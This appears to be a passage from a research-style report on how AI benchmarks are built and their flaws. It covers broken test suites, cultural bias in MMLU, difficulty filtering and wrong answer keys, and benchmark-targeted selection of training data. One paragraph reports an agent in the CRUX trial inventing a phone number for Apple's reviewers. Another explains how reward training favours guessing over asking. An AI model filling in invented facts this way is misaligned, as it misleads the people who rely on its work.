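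Some of these tasks had the opposite flaw. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed some of the broken ones. The score therefore contains errors in both directions, and adding a fixed number of points can't correct it.

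METR's study seems to contradict the first OpenAI audit. Its maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found only one problem whose tests had rejected an acceptable solution. But one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI also asked a different question, whether a working solution could fail the tests, whereas METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept a particular solution. If a solution fixed the bug with untidy code but failed the tests, OpenAI would count it as wrongly rejected and METR would not.

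### Questions that assume a country

A question with one agreed answer can still require knowledge of a particular place. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, includes exam questions on American law, accounting and history. Many developers translate MMLU to measure how well a model works in other languages, so *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) studied how much of the test depends on such knowledge. The study used 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three of its 200 annotators reviewed each question, and the majority decided whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

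By this test, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of those that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the tags for a particular culture, South Asian culture for 4% and African culture for 1.1%. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Dialect alone accounted for 0.5% of the culturally sensitive questions.

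The 28% depends on some debatable choices. Every subject counts equally, however many questions it has in MMLU. The annotators marked every item in Moral Scenarios, a subject whose instructions refer to moral standards in the US, as sensitive to culture or region. They marked about 3% of science and technology questions this way, compared with 68% in the humanities.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the annotated questions and on two subsets of them. Compared with the full sample, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the questions that needed no cultural knowledge, and 5.7 changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions. Cultural knowledge may not explain all of this difference, because the sensitive subset is less than half the size of the other, which makes its scores noisier, and over half of its questions are from the humanities, where some models may be stronger.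 Still, a developer choosing a model for Kenya can't rely on a high score on American history questions translated into Swahili.

These were 2024 models. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, now describes tests such as MMLU as increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A model that knows nearly every answer in MMLU has learned the American material too, but its score is little evidence that it knows African inheritance law, which the test barely covers.

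### The case for gradable tasks

Benchmark makers have good reasons to choose clear tasks that can be graded automatically. Other people can rerun an automatic test on a new model and get comparable results. Clear tasks make the answers easier to check. To test APEX-Accounting, accountants who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers differed from the official ones on only three of 276 criteria. With vaguer tasks, nobody could tell whether a low score was due to the model or the question.

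The time that grading takes is another reason. Nine models attempted each of the 160 accounting tasks eight times, producing 11,520 answers that required about 157,000 verdicts on individual criteria. At one minute per verdict, a human grader would need around 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Human graders are also inconsistent. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions that their own projects had accepted, so a model's score on a benchmark graded by one maintainer could depend on who that maintainer was. A flawed automatic test affects every model in the same way, unless some have memorised the expected solution. Its flaws are also easier to find, because anyone with access to the tests can read them, as OpenAI's auditors did.

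In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 considers it a practical compromise to use tasks that are easy to collect and check, and suggests giving benchmarks more accurate names. APEX-Accounting, for example, might be called a test of month-end bookkeeping with complete files, since it also leaves out tax and audit. An accurate name would stop people from reading too much into a score, though they still would not know how models perform on the rest of the job.

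### Other ways of grading

Expert rubrics allow partial credit for open-ended work, but they include only what the expert thought of in advance. The criteria in APEX-Accounting cover the final answer and exclude anything the request didn't ask for, so a warning about an unrelated error in the accounts earns no points, even though an employer would value it.

Applying rubrics on a large scale usually requires a model as grader. Benchek and colleagues tested their grading model on 1,687 criteria that three experts had each judged, and it agreed with the majority of the experts 97.1% of the time. They also checked for favouritism by having the model attempt the tasks and grade its own answers. It scored 37.1%, far below the top-scoring models.

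Small grading errors add up when a result depends on many verdicts. The grader wrongly rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met, or 2.6%. If such errors were independent, it would give a flawless answer with 14 criteria full marks only 70% of the time, and eight such answers in a row only about 5% of the time. This matters because the benchmark measures reliability as the share of tasks that a model completes perfectly in all eight attempts. No model exceeded 2.6% on this measure. The models certainly made real mistakes, and the grading errors probably cluster in a few difficult criteria, so their true effect should be smaller. But even a perfect accountant might score well below 100%.

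Kapoor and colleagues propose evaluating some tasks without a fixed scoring rule. In their project, CRUX, 17 researchers give an agent a long real-world task and then study the record of what it did. In the first trial, an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had responded. The agent forgot where to find the right login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and a person had to step in for one of these errors. The invented number is what one would expect from an agent that fills in missing facts instead of asking for them, a habit that the 24 deleted accounting tasks could have revealed.

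A field trial like this is expensive, hard to repeat, and has a sample of one, so an agent that succeeds only one time in five could still pass. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits because they want early warning of what agents can do at their best. Benchmarks can understate this when agents fail for incidental reasons, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA. Field trials also use proxies. In this one, Apple's approval stood in for a good app, and the researchers chose a simple app because they were mainly interested in the submission process.

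Epoch AI suggests testing models in settings where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch AI asks whether a model could also win a short-story contest or publish an article in a law review. Such judges can assess taste, which automatic tests leave out, but a prize also depends on the other entries and on the preferences of that year's jury. When people want frequent results, they also tend to replace human grading with automatic grading. OpenAI designed the professional tasks in GDPval for experts to grade, but according to Kapoor and colleagues, people commonly report results from a version with an automatic grader.

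### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers apply the same admission criterion when they train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In its simplest form, training tries to increase

*J* = average over tasks *x* of Σ π(*y* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*),

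where the sum runs over possible responses *y*, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y*, and *r* is 1 if the program accepts it and 0 if not. A task that no program can check has no *r*, so it doesn't enter the average at all.

The formula also affects how the model behaves on the tasks that are included. Many training methods compare each response with the model's average reward on the task. If the model is missing a fact and guesses it correctly with probability *p*, and nearly all its responses are guesses, the average is about *p*. A correct guess then scores 1 − *p* above the average, while a wrong guess and a sensible question both score *p* below it. Training on such a task therefore makes questions rarer. Developers can add tasks that reward good questions, but they then need a way to recognise a good question.

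Kapoor and colleagues argue that limiting benchmarks to tasks that are easy to grade makes the scores misleading, because any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Some platforms, such as Harbor, support both benchmarking and training. METR similarly suspects that models do better on work that a program can check than on other work. Neither group tested whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks without a checker.

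METR's larger study provides some indirect evidence that the other skills improve as well. The main change from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was better code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. But the study can't show whether training on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because developers also train models on human preferences and on ratings by other models. To test this, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, only one of them on checkable tasks, and have people compare the copies' work on other tasks without knowing which copy produced which.

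METR expects much to depend on whether models can replace automatic checks as graders during training. If they can, developers could train models to write documentation, follow good style and decide whether to ask a question. The grading model's scores would then be the proxy, and a model trained to raise them could also learn the grader's errors.

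## Benchmarks limited to questions that current models fail

After selecting questions that can be graded, many designers select again by difficulty, which is called difficulty filtering. They run a chosen set of current models on the candidate questions and discard those that too many of the models answer correctly. APEX-Accounting used this method to pick the hardest of its bookkeeping tasks. Designers who filter this way use the models' failure as a proxy for a question being both sound and hard.

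### From SWAG to the benchmarks of 2026

The method grew out of adversarial filtering, which Zellers and colleagues introduced in 2018 with SWAG. In this test, a model picks the most likely continuation of a described scene. A language model wrote many wrong endings for each scene. The researchers trained classifiers to tell these from the real ending, replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers caught easily, and repeated the process. Within months, Google's BERT model nearly matched people on SWAG. HellaSwag followed in 2019, with better machine-written endings and BERT as the filter. The best models then scored below 50%, while people scored above 95%.

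WinoGrande, from the same year, tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Its filter ran simple classifiers on embeddings of the questions and dropped those that the classifiers got right too often. These early filters were mainly meant to remove questions that a model could answer from accidental clues in the wording.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) applies a similar test to whole questions. It collects very hard academic questions that the leading models of the time failed. Three later benchmarks use milder rules. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, such as its food and transit rules. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tests whether models can match photographs and drawings of the same building. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) uses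 language models to write exam questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Filtering models | Questions kept by the filter | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTWBench, everyday questions | 2,665 | 7 | At least one model fails | 1,696 |
| ARCH-B | 2,200 | 4 | At least two models fail | 1,013, of which 354 passed manual selection |
| ActuBench, multiple choice | 200 | About 50 | The half with the lowest average accuracy | 100 |

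### Why designers remove easy questions

A question that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so it can't separate them. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, puts a number on this. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, use a common version, in which a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

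*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. In this version, the information that one answer gives about θ is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25*a*² when the model has an even chance and about 0.02*a*² when it has a 98% chance. One question of the first kind is therefore worth about 13 of the second, and a filtered benchmark can be much shorter and cheaper to run.

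The formula gives the same low value for a 2% chance. A question that every current model fails is as useless for comparing those models as one they all pass. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* that a sound question can separate models poorly if its difficulty doesn't suit them. A set of questions that every current model fails becomes informative only when better models arrive.

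### Wrong answer keys

A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the official answer, the key, is wrong. Suppose 5% of the candidates have a wrong key, and the filtering model matches the key on 80% of the sound questions and on none of the faulty ones. The filter keeps all the faulty questions but only a fifth of the sound ones, so the faulty share rises to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%.

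Even a perfect model could then score only about 79%. The problem also gets worse as models improve. With the same candidates, if the filtering model matches 95% of the sound keys, 51% of the keys left after filtering are faulty.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Two independent groups had already checked the labels of its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could filter the images and count the wrong labels among those that remained. By the main set of checks, 11.1% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 26% of those images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were what a benchmark designer would want: they showed a single, correctly labelled object, and no classifier named anything in the picture.

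In the example with 5% wrong keys, keeping only items that a second model also fails would raise the faulty share of the surviving items from 21% to 57% if the models made their errors independently. Real models tend to fail on the same hard items, so more sound items survive and the faulty share rises more slowly. On ImageNet, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving items halved.

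The results are for images labeled from a fixed list, so the percentages don't carry over to exam questions. The mechanism should still apply, because a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key will be marked wrong every time.

#### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some corrections changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers.

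The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many questions mattered. Seven models gained 30 to 40 points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and about 8 to 12 points on the whole text-only set. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up roughly a quarter of the set. No model overtook another, although some gaps between them shrank.

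One of the corrected questions was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes tokens and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original key gave an answer below 1, because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that applied the theory correctly would have been marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1.

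The audit by Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models as part of the evidence about which answer keys were wrong. This may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

Epoch AI found errors on a similar scale in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

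Neither figure shows how many errors filtering caused. Measuring that would require auditing the rejected candidates too and comparing the two error rates. Very hard questions are also difficult to write and check, even without filtering. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, its reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Its organisers later paid for reports of errors and had students solve a sample of the questions. Other errors come from older benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in the GSM8K mathematics questions and in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappeared in later benchmarks that reused their questions.

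#### Checking the survivors

ImageNet-A is an older set of photographs that a classifier had got wrong. After filtering, people picked out clear pictures of single objects. One annotator checked a sample for Guo and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images where the annotator could decide whether the label was right, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. The plausible range is 5% to 16%, so the rate may be slightly higher or lower than ImageNet's, but it is far below the 61% above. The manual selection is a likely reason, though this filter also differed in letting the classifier choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

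Two researchers reviewed every question released in ARCH-B. The final set contains 22% of the candidates that all four models had failed, 30% of those that three had failed, and 40% of those that two had failed. This pattern would be expected if questions that every model fails are often faulty. But the researchers were also balancing the types of question, so faults may not explain the whole difference.

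Researchers can also use model failures to find errors in an existing test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice exam question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys among 73 questions. The other rechecked questions were hard, needed a picture, or referred to another question.

A benchmark can stay hard after its faulty items are removed. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 36 models had an accuracy of 22% on these images, and 44% on the 444 that both sets of checks confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Wrong or ambiguous labels had caused much of the apparent difficulty.

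### Dependence on the filtering models

Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of a set of candidate questions correctly and make their errors independently. If the designer keeps only the questions that A fails, A scores 0% on the finished benchmark and B scores 70%, although they are equally good. Real models share many errors, so B's advantage would be smaller, but the comparison would still be unfair to A.

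Huang and colleagues tested for this kind of distortion with a leave-one-out experiment. For each of the seven models, they filtered the questions using the other six, then tested the omitted model on the questions that remained. The middle column of the table gives each model's score on the published set, filtered using all seven models. The last column gives its score on the set filtered without it.

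| Model | All 2,665 questions | Set it helped select | Set selected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 83.9% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron Super | 70.9% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 46.9% | 52.9% |

Selecting questions without the tested model lowered its score by 8 to 16 points. The four weakest models in the table scored within three points of the average for the models used to select the questions. Mistral Large scored 20.7 points above that average, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its greater ability. They conclude that the filter adds almost no bias for mid-ranked models.

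The last two columns show a bias that this conclusion leaves out. Every model did worse on the set it had helped to select, by 0.8 points for Mistral Large and 6.0 for Llama. Including a model in the pool adds the questions that only that model fails, which lowers its score. Llama alone failed about 190 questions, and Mistral Large alone about 17.

The filter can't change the order of the seven models in the pool, because all of them had answered the 969 discarded questions correctly and so each lost the same number of correct answers. The gaps between their scores grew, and Mistral Large's lead over Llama rose from 17.7 points to 27.7.

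A model that was not used to select the questions has an advantage over those that were, because the filter may discard questions it would have failed. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the selection, scored 72.0% on all the questions, 1.9 points behind Gemma 4, but both scored 59.0% on the published set. Qwen must have failed about 50 of the 969 discarded questions, while Gemma 4 failed none. With the same overall score but no failures among the discarded questions, Qwen would have scored about 56% on the published set. The comparison is therefore biased by about three points, which is small compared with the differences between strong and weak models but enough to erase a narrow lead.

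OpenTWBench uses a lenient rule. A benchmark that keeps only the questions every filtering model fails puts those models at a much greater disadvantage, since their scores would start at zero.

The screening models' scores may not stay at zero, because a model that fails a question once can pass it the next time. The four models that screened ARCH-B together gave 565 correct answers to the 354 final questions during screening. In the published evaluation, three of them alone gave 645. Changes in prompts or settings may have contributed, but a rise is expected whenever a filter keeps some questions because models happened to fail them. Most of the difficulty was not due to chance, though. Models not used in screening averaged 29% on the questions that all four screening models had failed, 41% on those that three had failed and 59% on those that two had failed.

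The choice of models also affects attempts to spot bad questions. Hu and colleagues ranked six models by overall performance and flagged questions on which weaker models did surprisingly well compared with stronger ones. They flagged 3.8% of the GSM8K questions when the models came from one family and 28.1% when they came from a mixture of families. A flag only marks a question for review, but deleting the flagged questions would produce very different benchmarks in the two cases.

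A filter also goes out of date. Huang and colleagues fixed their pool of models on 24 August 2026, when those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the selected questions. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. The questions still distinguished between models but no longer showed the limit of what models could do.

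### Changes in the mix of skills

Difficulty filtering removes a larger fraction of the questions on skills that models have mastered. The rule for a dialect's share of filtered web text also applies here. A skill's new share of the questions is its old share times the models' failure rate on that skill, divided by their failure rate on all the candidates. For example, if the candidates are half calculations and half terminology questions, and models fail 40% of the calculations and 5% of the terminology questions, calculations make up 89% of the filtered set.

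Schmidt made part of this selection before writing any questions for ActuBench, leaving out questions on precise terminology and on checking for consistency because leading models had solved nearly all such questions in trials. Of the 100 hardest questions in the multiple-choice set, 46 are calculations. The next largest group is 17 questions that turn a familiar concept around. The software that wrote the questions already favoured calculations, so the filter didn't cause the whole imbalance. A second set has 100 questions that models answer in their own words. These are all calculations, because calculations had separated models best in trials.

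ARCH-B offers a cleaner comparison because it started with 200 questions of each of 11 types. The two types on which models had their lowest average scores made up 18% of the candidates but 29% of the final set. In one, a model chooses the photograph that matches a floor plan, and in the other it picks out the photograph of a different building. The manual review also affected the mix, but the shift is in the direction expected from this rule.

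The effect of such a shift depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. Paquin and Jain used the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 MMLU questions to estimate one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for the remaining subjects. The correlation between the two was 0.965, so a model that is good at one is nearly always good at the other, and a moderate change in the mix would barely alter most rankings.

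The exceptions are models with unusual strengths. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 11 (22%) were not among the best 50 in STEM. Paquin and Jain describe this as a drawback for anyone who picks a model for technical work by its total score. But they also found that about 14% of the top 50 would drop out if models were ranked on a random set of questions as small as the STEM set, and about 22% if they were ranked on a random group of subjects of similar size. The STEM result is therefore a fair reason to be cautious about relying on total scores, but weak evidence that STEM is a separate skill.

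Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly tests factual recall, and that filtering by difficulty, as was done for MMLU-Pro, doesn't solve the problem of mixing recall with reasoning in one score. The second point is sound in principle, since a question can be harder because it requires more reasoning or because it asks about a more obscure fact. But their evidence for it is indirect, because they audited MMLU itself, not a filtered version. They also treated STEM as a stand-in for reasoning, although biology requires a lot of recall and formal logic counts as non-STEM in MMLU.

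### Filtered scores and everyday competence

A low score on a filtered set doesn't mean that a model usually fails at ordinary tasks. Llama's 46.9% on the published OpenTWBench questions looks poor, but it had answered all 969 discarded questions correctly. Its accuracy on all the candidates is

(969 / 2,665) × 100% + (1,696 / 2,665) × 46.9% ≈ 66%.

Even that is accuracy on a collection of test questions, which may not have the same mix as the questions people ask. A low score may also be partly due to errors in the answer key, but it does support the claim that the model fails many of the remaining questions that are sound.

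Non-experts recruited online scored 35% on ARCH-B, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scored 84%. The gap doesn't show that the model finds its way around buildings better than they do, because the participants received the same pay whatever their accuracy, and many may never have read an architectural drawing.

A high score is better evidence, since a model that answers hard questions will usually answer easy ones of the same kind. This still needs testing, because Qwen, a new model, got about 5% of the discarded OpenTWBench questions wrong even though every model in the pool had answered them correctly. A high score is weaker evidence of skills that the filter has removed from the benchmark. Four models answered 98 of ActuBench's 100 hardest multiple-choice questions correctly, which suggests that few of the answer keys are wrong but gives no direct evidence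 of how precisely those models use insurance terms. Scores may also depend on the format. The best score was 87% on the second set, where models had to write their own answers.

A general ranking can also obscure differences between everyday knowledge and exam knowledge. Huang and colleagues ranked 107 models on their everyday questions and on Taiwan's national professional exams, and the two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Yet seven models that developers had tuned for Taiwan ranked on average 6.9 places higher on the everyday questions than on the exams. One model accounts for much of that average, and several of the seven often failed to give answers in the required format. When the researchers read the answers more leniently, the average difference was 15.6 places. A developer who relied on the exams alone to choose a model to help people in Taiwan with daily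 life could overlook these models.

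## How benchmarks shape the choice of training data

Developers often choose a filter by filtering the same pool of text in several ways, training a small model on each result, and building the full training set with the filter whose model scores best on a set of benchmarks. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, describes using small training runs in this way to check datasets before scaling up the best ones. Text that helps only with skills the benchmarks don't test adds nothing to the score, so this method can leave it out of the training set.

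### The cost of text that no benchmark rewards

Text of this kind lowers the score slightly, because it takes up room. The models in a comparison usually train on the same number of tokens, so if a share *u* of them teaches nothing that the benchmarks test, only 1 − *u* is left for the rest. The results in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* allow a rough estimate of the penalty. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on ten times as many tokens of unfiltered web text, its average score on ten benchmarks rose from 56.0 to 63.3. If every tenfold increase adds the same 7.3 points, the penalty is

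7.3 × log₁₀(1 / (1 − *u*)).

This is about 0.33 points when *u* is 10% and 0.003 points when it is 0.1%. When the same training was repeated with different random seeds, the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. A team might therefore notice that a kind of text lowers scores if it fills a tenth of the training set, but not if it is a dialect that fills a thousandth. Whether the dialect is kept then depends on the side effects of filters chosen for other reasons. If the filter that works best for science questions also removes the dialect, the scores won't reflect that loss.

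### The search for DCLM's reference set

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments while developing DCLM-Baseline, and they chose its reference set by benchmark score. They report a main score on 22 tasks and an average over all 53, so readers can calculate the average for the other 31.

| Reference set | 22 main tasks | All 53 tasks | Other 31 tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 21.4 | 7.5 |
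| Wikipedia, web pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 19.1 | 7.3 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 18.7 | 7.3 |

The winning reference set did much better on the tasks that decided the choice and no better on the others. However, the other tasks were so hard for these models that they scored close to 0, the level of random guessing, so those tasks could hardly have revealed a difference. The choice of threshold was less clear. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages, which gave the best main score, 41.0 compared with 39.8 for the top 15%. On the other 31 tasks, however, keeping 10% scored 7.5 and keeping 15% scored 8.5.

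Their choice still did better with more training. After training on 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.7 on the other 31 tasks by the same calculation when trained on DCLM-Baseline, and 12.2 when trained on FineWeb-Edu. On the main tasks, small models' results also predicted those of larger models well. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data, the scores of models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98.

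In another experiment, they replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, program code and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This raised the main score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when it came from DCLM-Baseline. A developer using DCLM-Baseline who went only by the score would have left out these useful sources.

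For their largest model, Li and colleagues nevertheless added big collections of code and mathematics, so that the model would be useful for those tasks too. They attribute the weakness of DCLM-Baseline models in both areas to their own focus on language understanding. They could correct this omission because they knew people want models to write code, but nobody can make the same correction for a skill that nobody has thought of.

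### Tests that respond early in training

Small models also limit the choice of benchmarks. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), which describes a competition to design better early tests, says that standard benchmarks give noisy, nearly random scores for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters during their first 200 billion training tokens.

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tests in nine languages and kept the 84 that gave a clear signal early in training. As with FineWeb, scores had to rise during training, be above chance and not be too noisy. They also wanted tests to rank models consistently from one point in training to the next. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes an earlier round, which reduced 185 tests to 96, and gives some of the thresholds. The rank correlation between training step and score had to be at least 0.5 on average. The signal-to-noise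 ratio (the average score after 30 billion tokens divided by the standard deviation between runs with different seeds) had to exceed 20.

This ratio includes the points that a model gets by guessing. A yes-or-no test with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points has a ratio of 26 and passes, although the models are only one standard deviation above chance. A free-form test with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 1 point has a ratio of 10 and fails, although the models are ten standard deviations above chance. Hugging Face exempted free-form tests from the rule and measured the distance from chance separately. Ai2 instead defines signal as a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, recommends choosing benchmarks with high signal and low noise, and finds that dropping noisy parts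 of a benchmark makes comparisons more reliable.

Hugging Face's rules excluded tests of abilities that models acquire late, such as mathematics, though it considers those tests useful. In Thai, no reasoning test passed, because the scores on all of them were too noisy and didn't rise steadily enough. A filter that damaged reasoning in Thai would have lost no points on the remaining tests unless it also damaged another ability, such as reading comprehension. However, keeping a test that produces only noise wouldn't have helped, since it would have favoured filters at random.

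Looking for a clear signal can also lead to better tests. Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face tried four Chinese versions of XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and found only the one written by native speakers reliable. But they acknowledge that they had no criterion for cultural fit, which many translated tests lack, and that their tests don't measure bias or diversity. They also warn that a test's behaviour early in training may change later.

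### Benchmark-targeted ranking

If developers keep adjusting filters until benchmark scores rise, they could instead select text for the benchmarks directly. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this with a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It has five steps:

1. Take example questions from the chosen benchmarks, and join each one with its answer and any explanation. When the researchers targeted the benchmarks they would test on, they used only the training questions, which are separate from the test questions.
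2. Convert these examples and 10 million sampled web pages into embeddings.
3. For each example, rank the 10 million pages by similarity. Each page's score is the best rank that any example gives it.
4. Train a fastText classifier to distinguish the best-ranked 10% of the sample from the rest.
5. Run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

The classifier is necessary because comparing billions of pages with every example would take too much computing. With more than 14,000 examples, a page gets into the top 10% of the sample only if it is among the 200 or so pages most similar to at least one example. Even the highest-ranked pages are only moderately similar to the questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

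Scoring a page by its best rank instead of an average can let in pages on unusual subjects that closely match only one question. In a test with 7-billion-parameter models, this method gave an average of 62.2, compared with 58.2 for a version that rewarded similarity to many questions. But pages that resemble none of the questions are still left out.

Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models on text from two pools, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. When they selected text by targeting the ten benchmarks used for testing, models needed much less compute to reach a given average score than models trained on text chosen by the DCLM-Baseline classifier. The abstract gives the saving as a factor of 2.1, while the detailed results give 1.8 for DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 for Nemotron-CC. Compared with unfiltered text, the saving was a factor of 4.7 for both pools.

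### What narrow targeting loses

Mizrahi and colleagues also targeted each of the ten benchmarks alone to see how precisely the method controls a model's abilities. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. PIQA is about how to do everyday physical tasks, and TriviaQA consists of quiz questions.

| Targeted benchmark | PIQA | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
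|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered text) | 78.2 | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 |
| PIQA | 82.6 | 60.5 | 27.0 | 17.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 75.1 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten | 81.3 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

Selecting text for PIQA halved the TriviaQA score compared with no filtering, while selecting for MMLU or TriviaQA made models worse at PIQA and HellaSwag. Targeting all ten benchmarks together avoided these losses.

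The researchers then trained models on 1.4 trillion tokens selected either for the original ten benchmarks or for 39 others, and tested the models on both sets of benchmarks.

| Selection | First pool, ten benchmarks | First pool, 39 benchmarks | Second pool, ten benchmarks | Second pool, 39 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
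| Targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks gave the best scores on those ten, but the average on the other 39 was about two points lower than when the filter targeted those 39. In the first pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb, that average was the same as without a filter. Scores on language understanding rose from 44.2 to 47.7, while scores on symbolic problem solving, a group of 15 arithmetic and logic tests, fell from 22.5 to 20.8. Targeting the 39 instead raised the symbolic score to 23.6.

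The loss in the symbolic score is uncertain. In Nemotron-CC, targeting the ten benchmarks raised that score from 22.7 to 25.5, although targeting the 39 raised it to 28.1. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how much scores on the ten benchmarks vary between training runs, but not how much these group scores vary.

The DCLM-Baseline classifier nearly matched the models that targeted the 39 benchmarks. However, all 39 come from the 53 tasks that Li and colleagues used, and at least eight were among the 22 in the main score they used to choose its reference set. Its good results on them are therefore weak evidence that it preserves abilities nobody tested during its development.

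Targeting all 39 benchmarks also lowered some scores. In both pools, the resulting models did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA than models trained on unfiltered text. In DCLM-RefinedWeb, HellaSwag fell from 60.5 to 58.3 and PIQA from 80.7 to 79.4. The HellaSwag loss is far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.18 points when Mizrahi and colleagues measured it in shorter training. Their fitted curves imply that the models trained on selected text needed at least twice as much computing to reach the same PIQA score as those trained on unfiltered text. Eight of the 39 benchmarks test common sense, but including them didn't prevent these losses. Wettig and colleagues had found that the best text for HellaSwag includes more about home and hobbies, which this selection may have lacked.

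The average score on the ten untargeted benchmarks hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of target benchmarks from one to five, but it rose steadily as they increased the number from five to 39.

Selecting text that resembled a respected source was less reliable. Text similar to Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9 on the ten benchmarks, about the same as no filter, and text similar to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lowered the average to 52.3. None of the ten benchmarks involves writing a program, so a team using them to compare filters would have rejected the GitHub-like text without learning whether it improved the model's ability to program.

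### Whether untested abilities must decline

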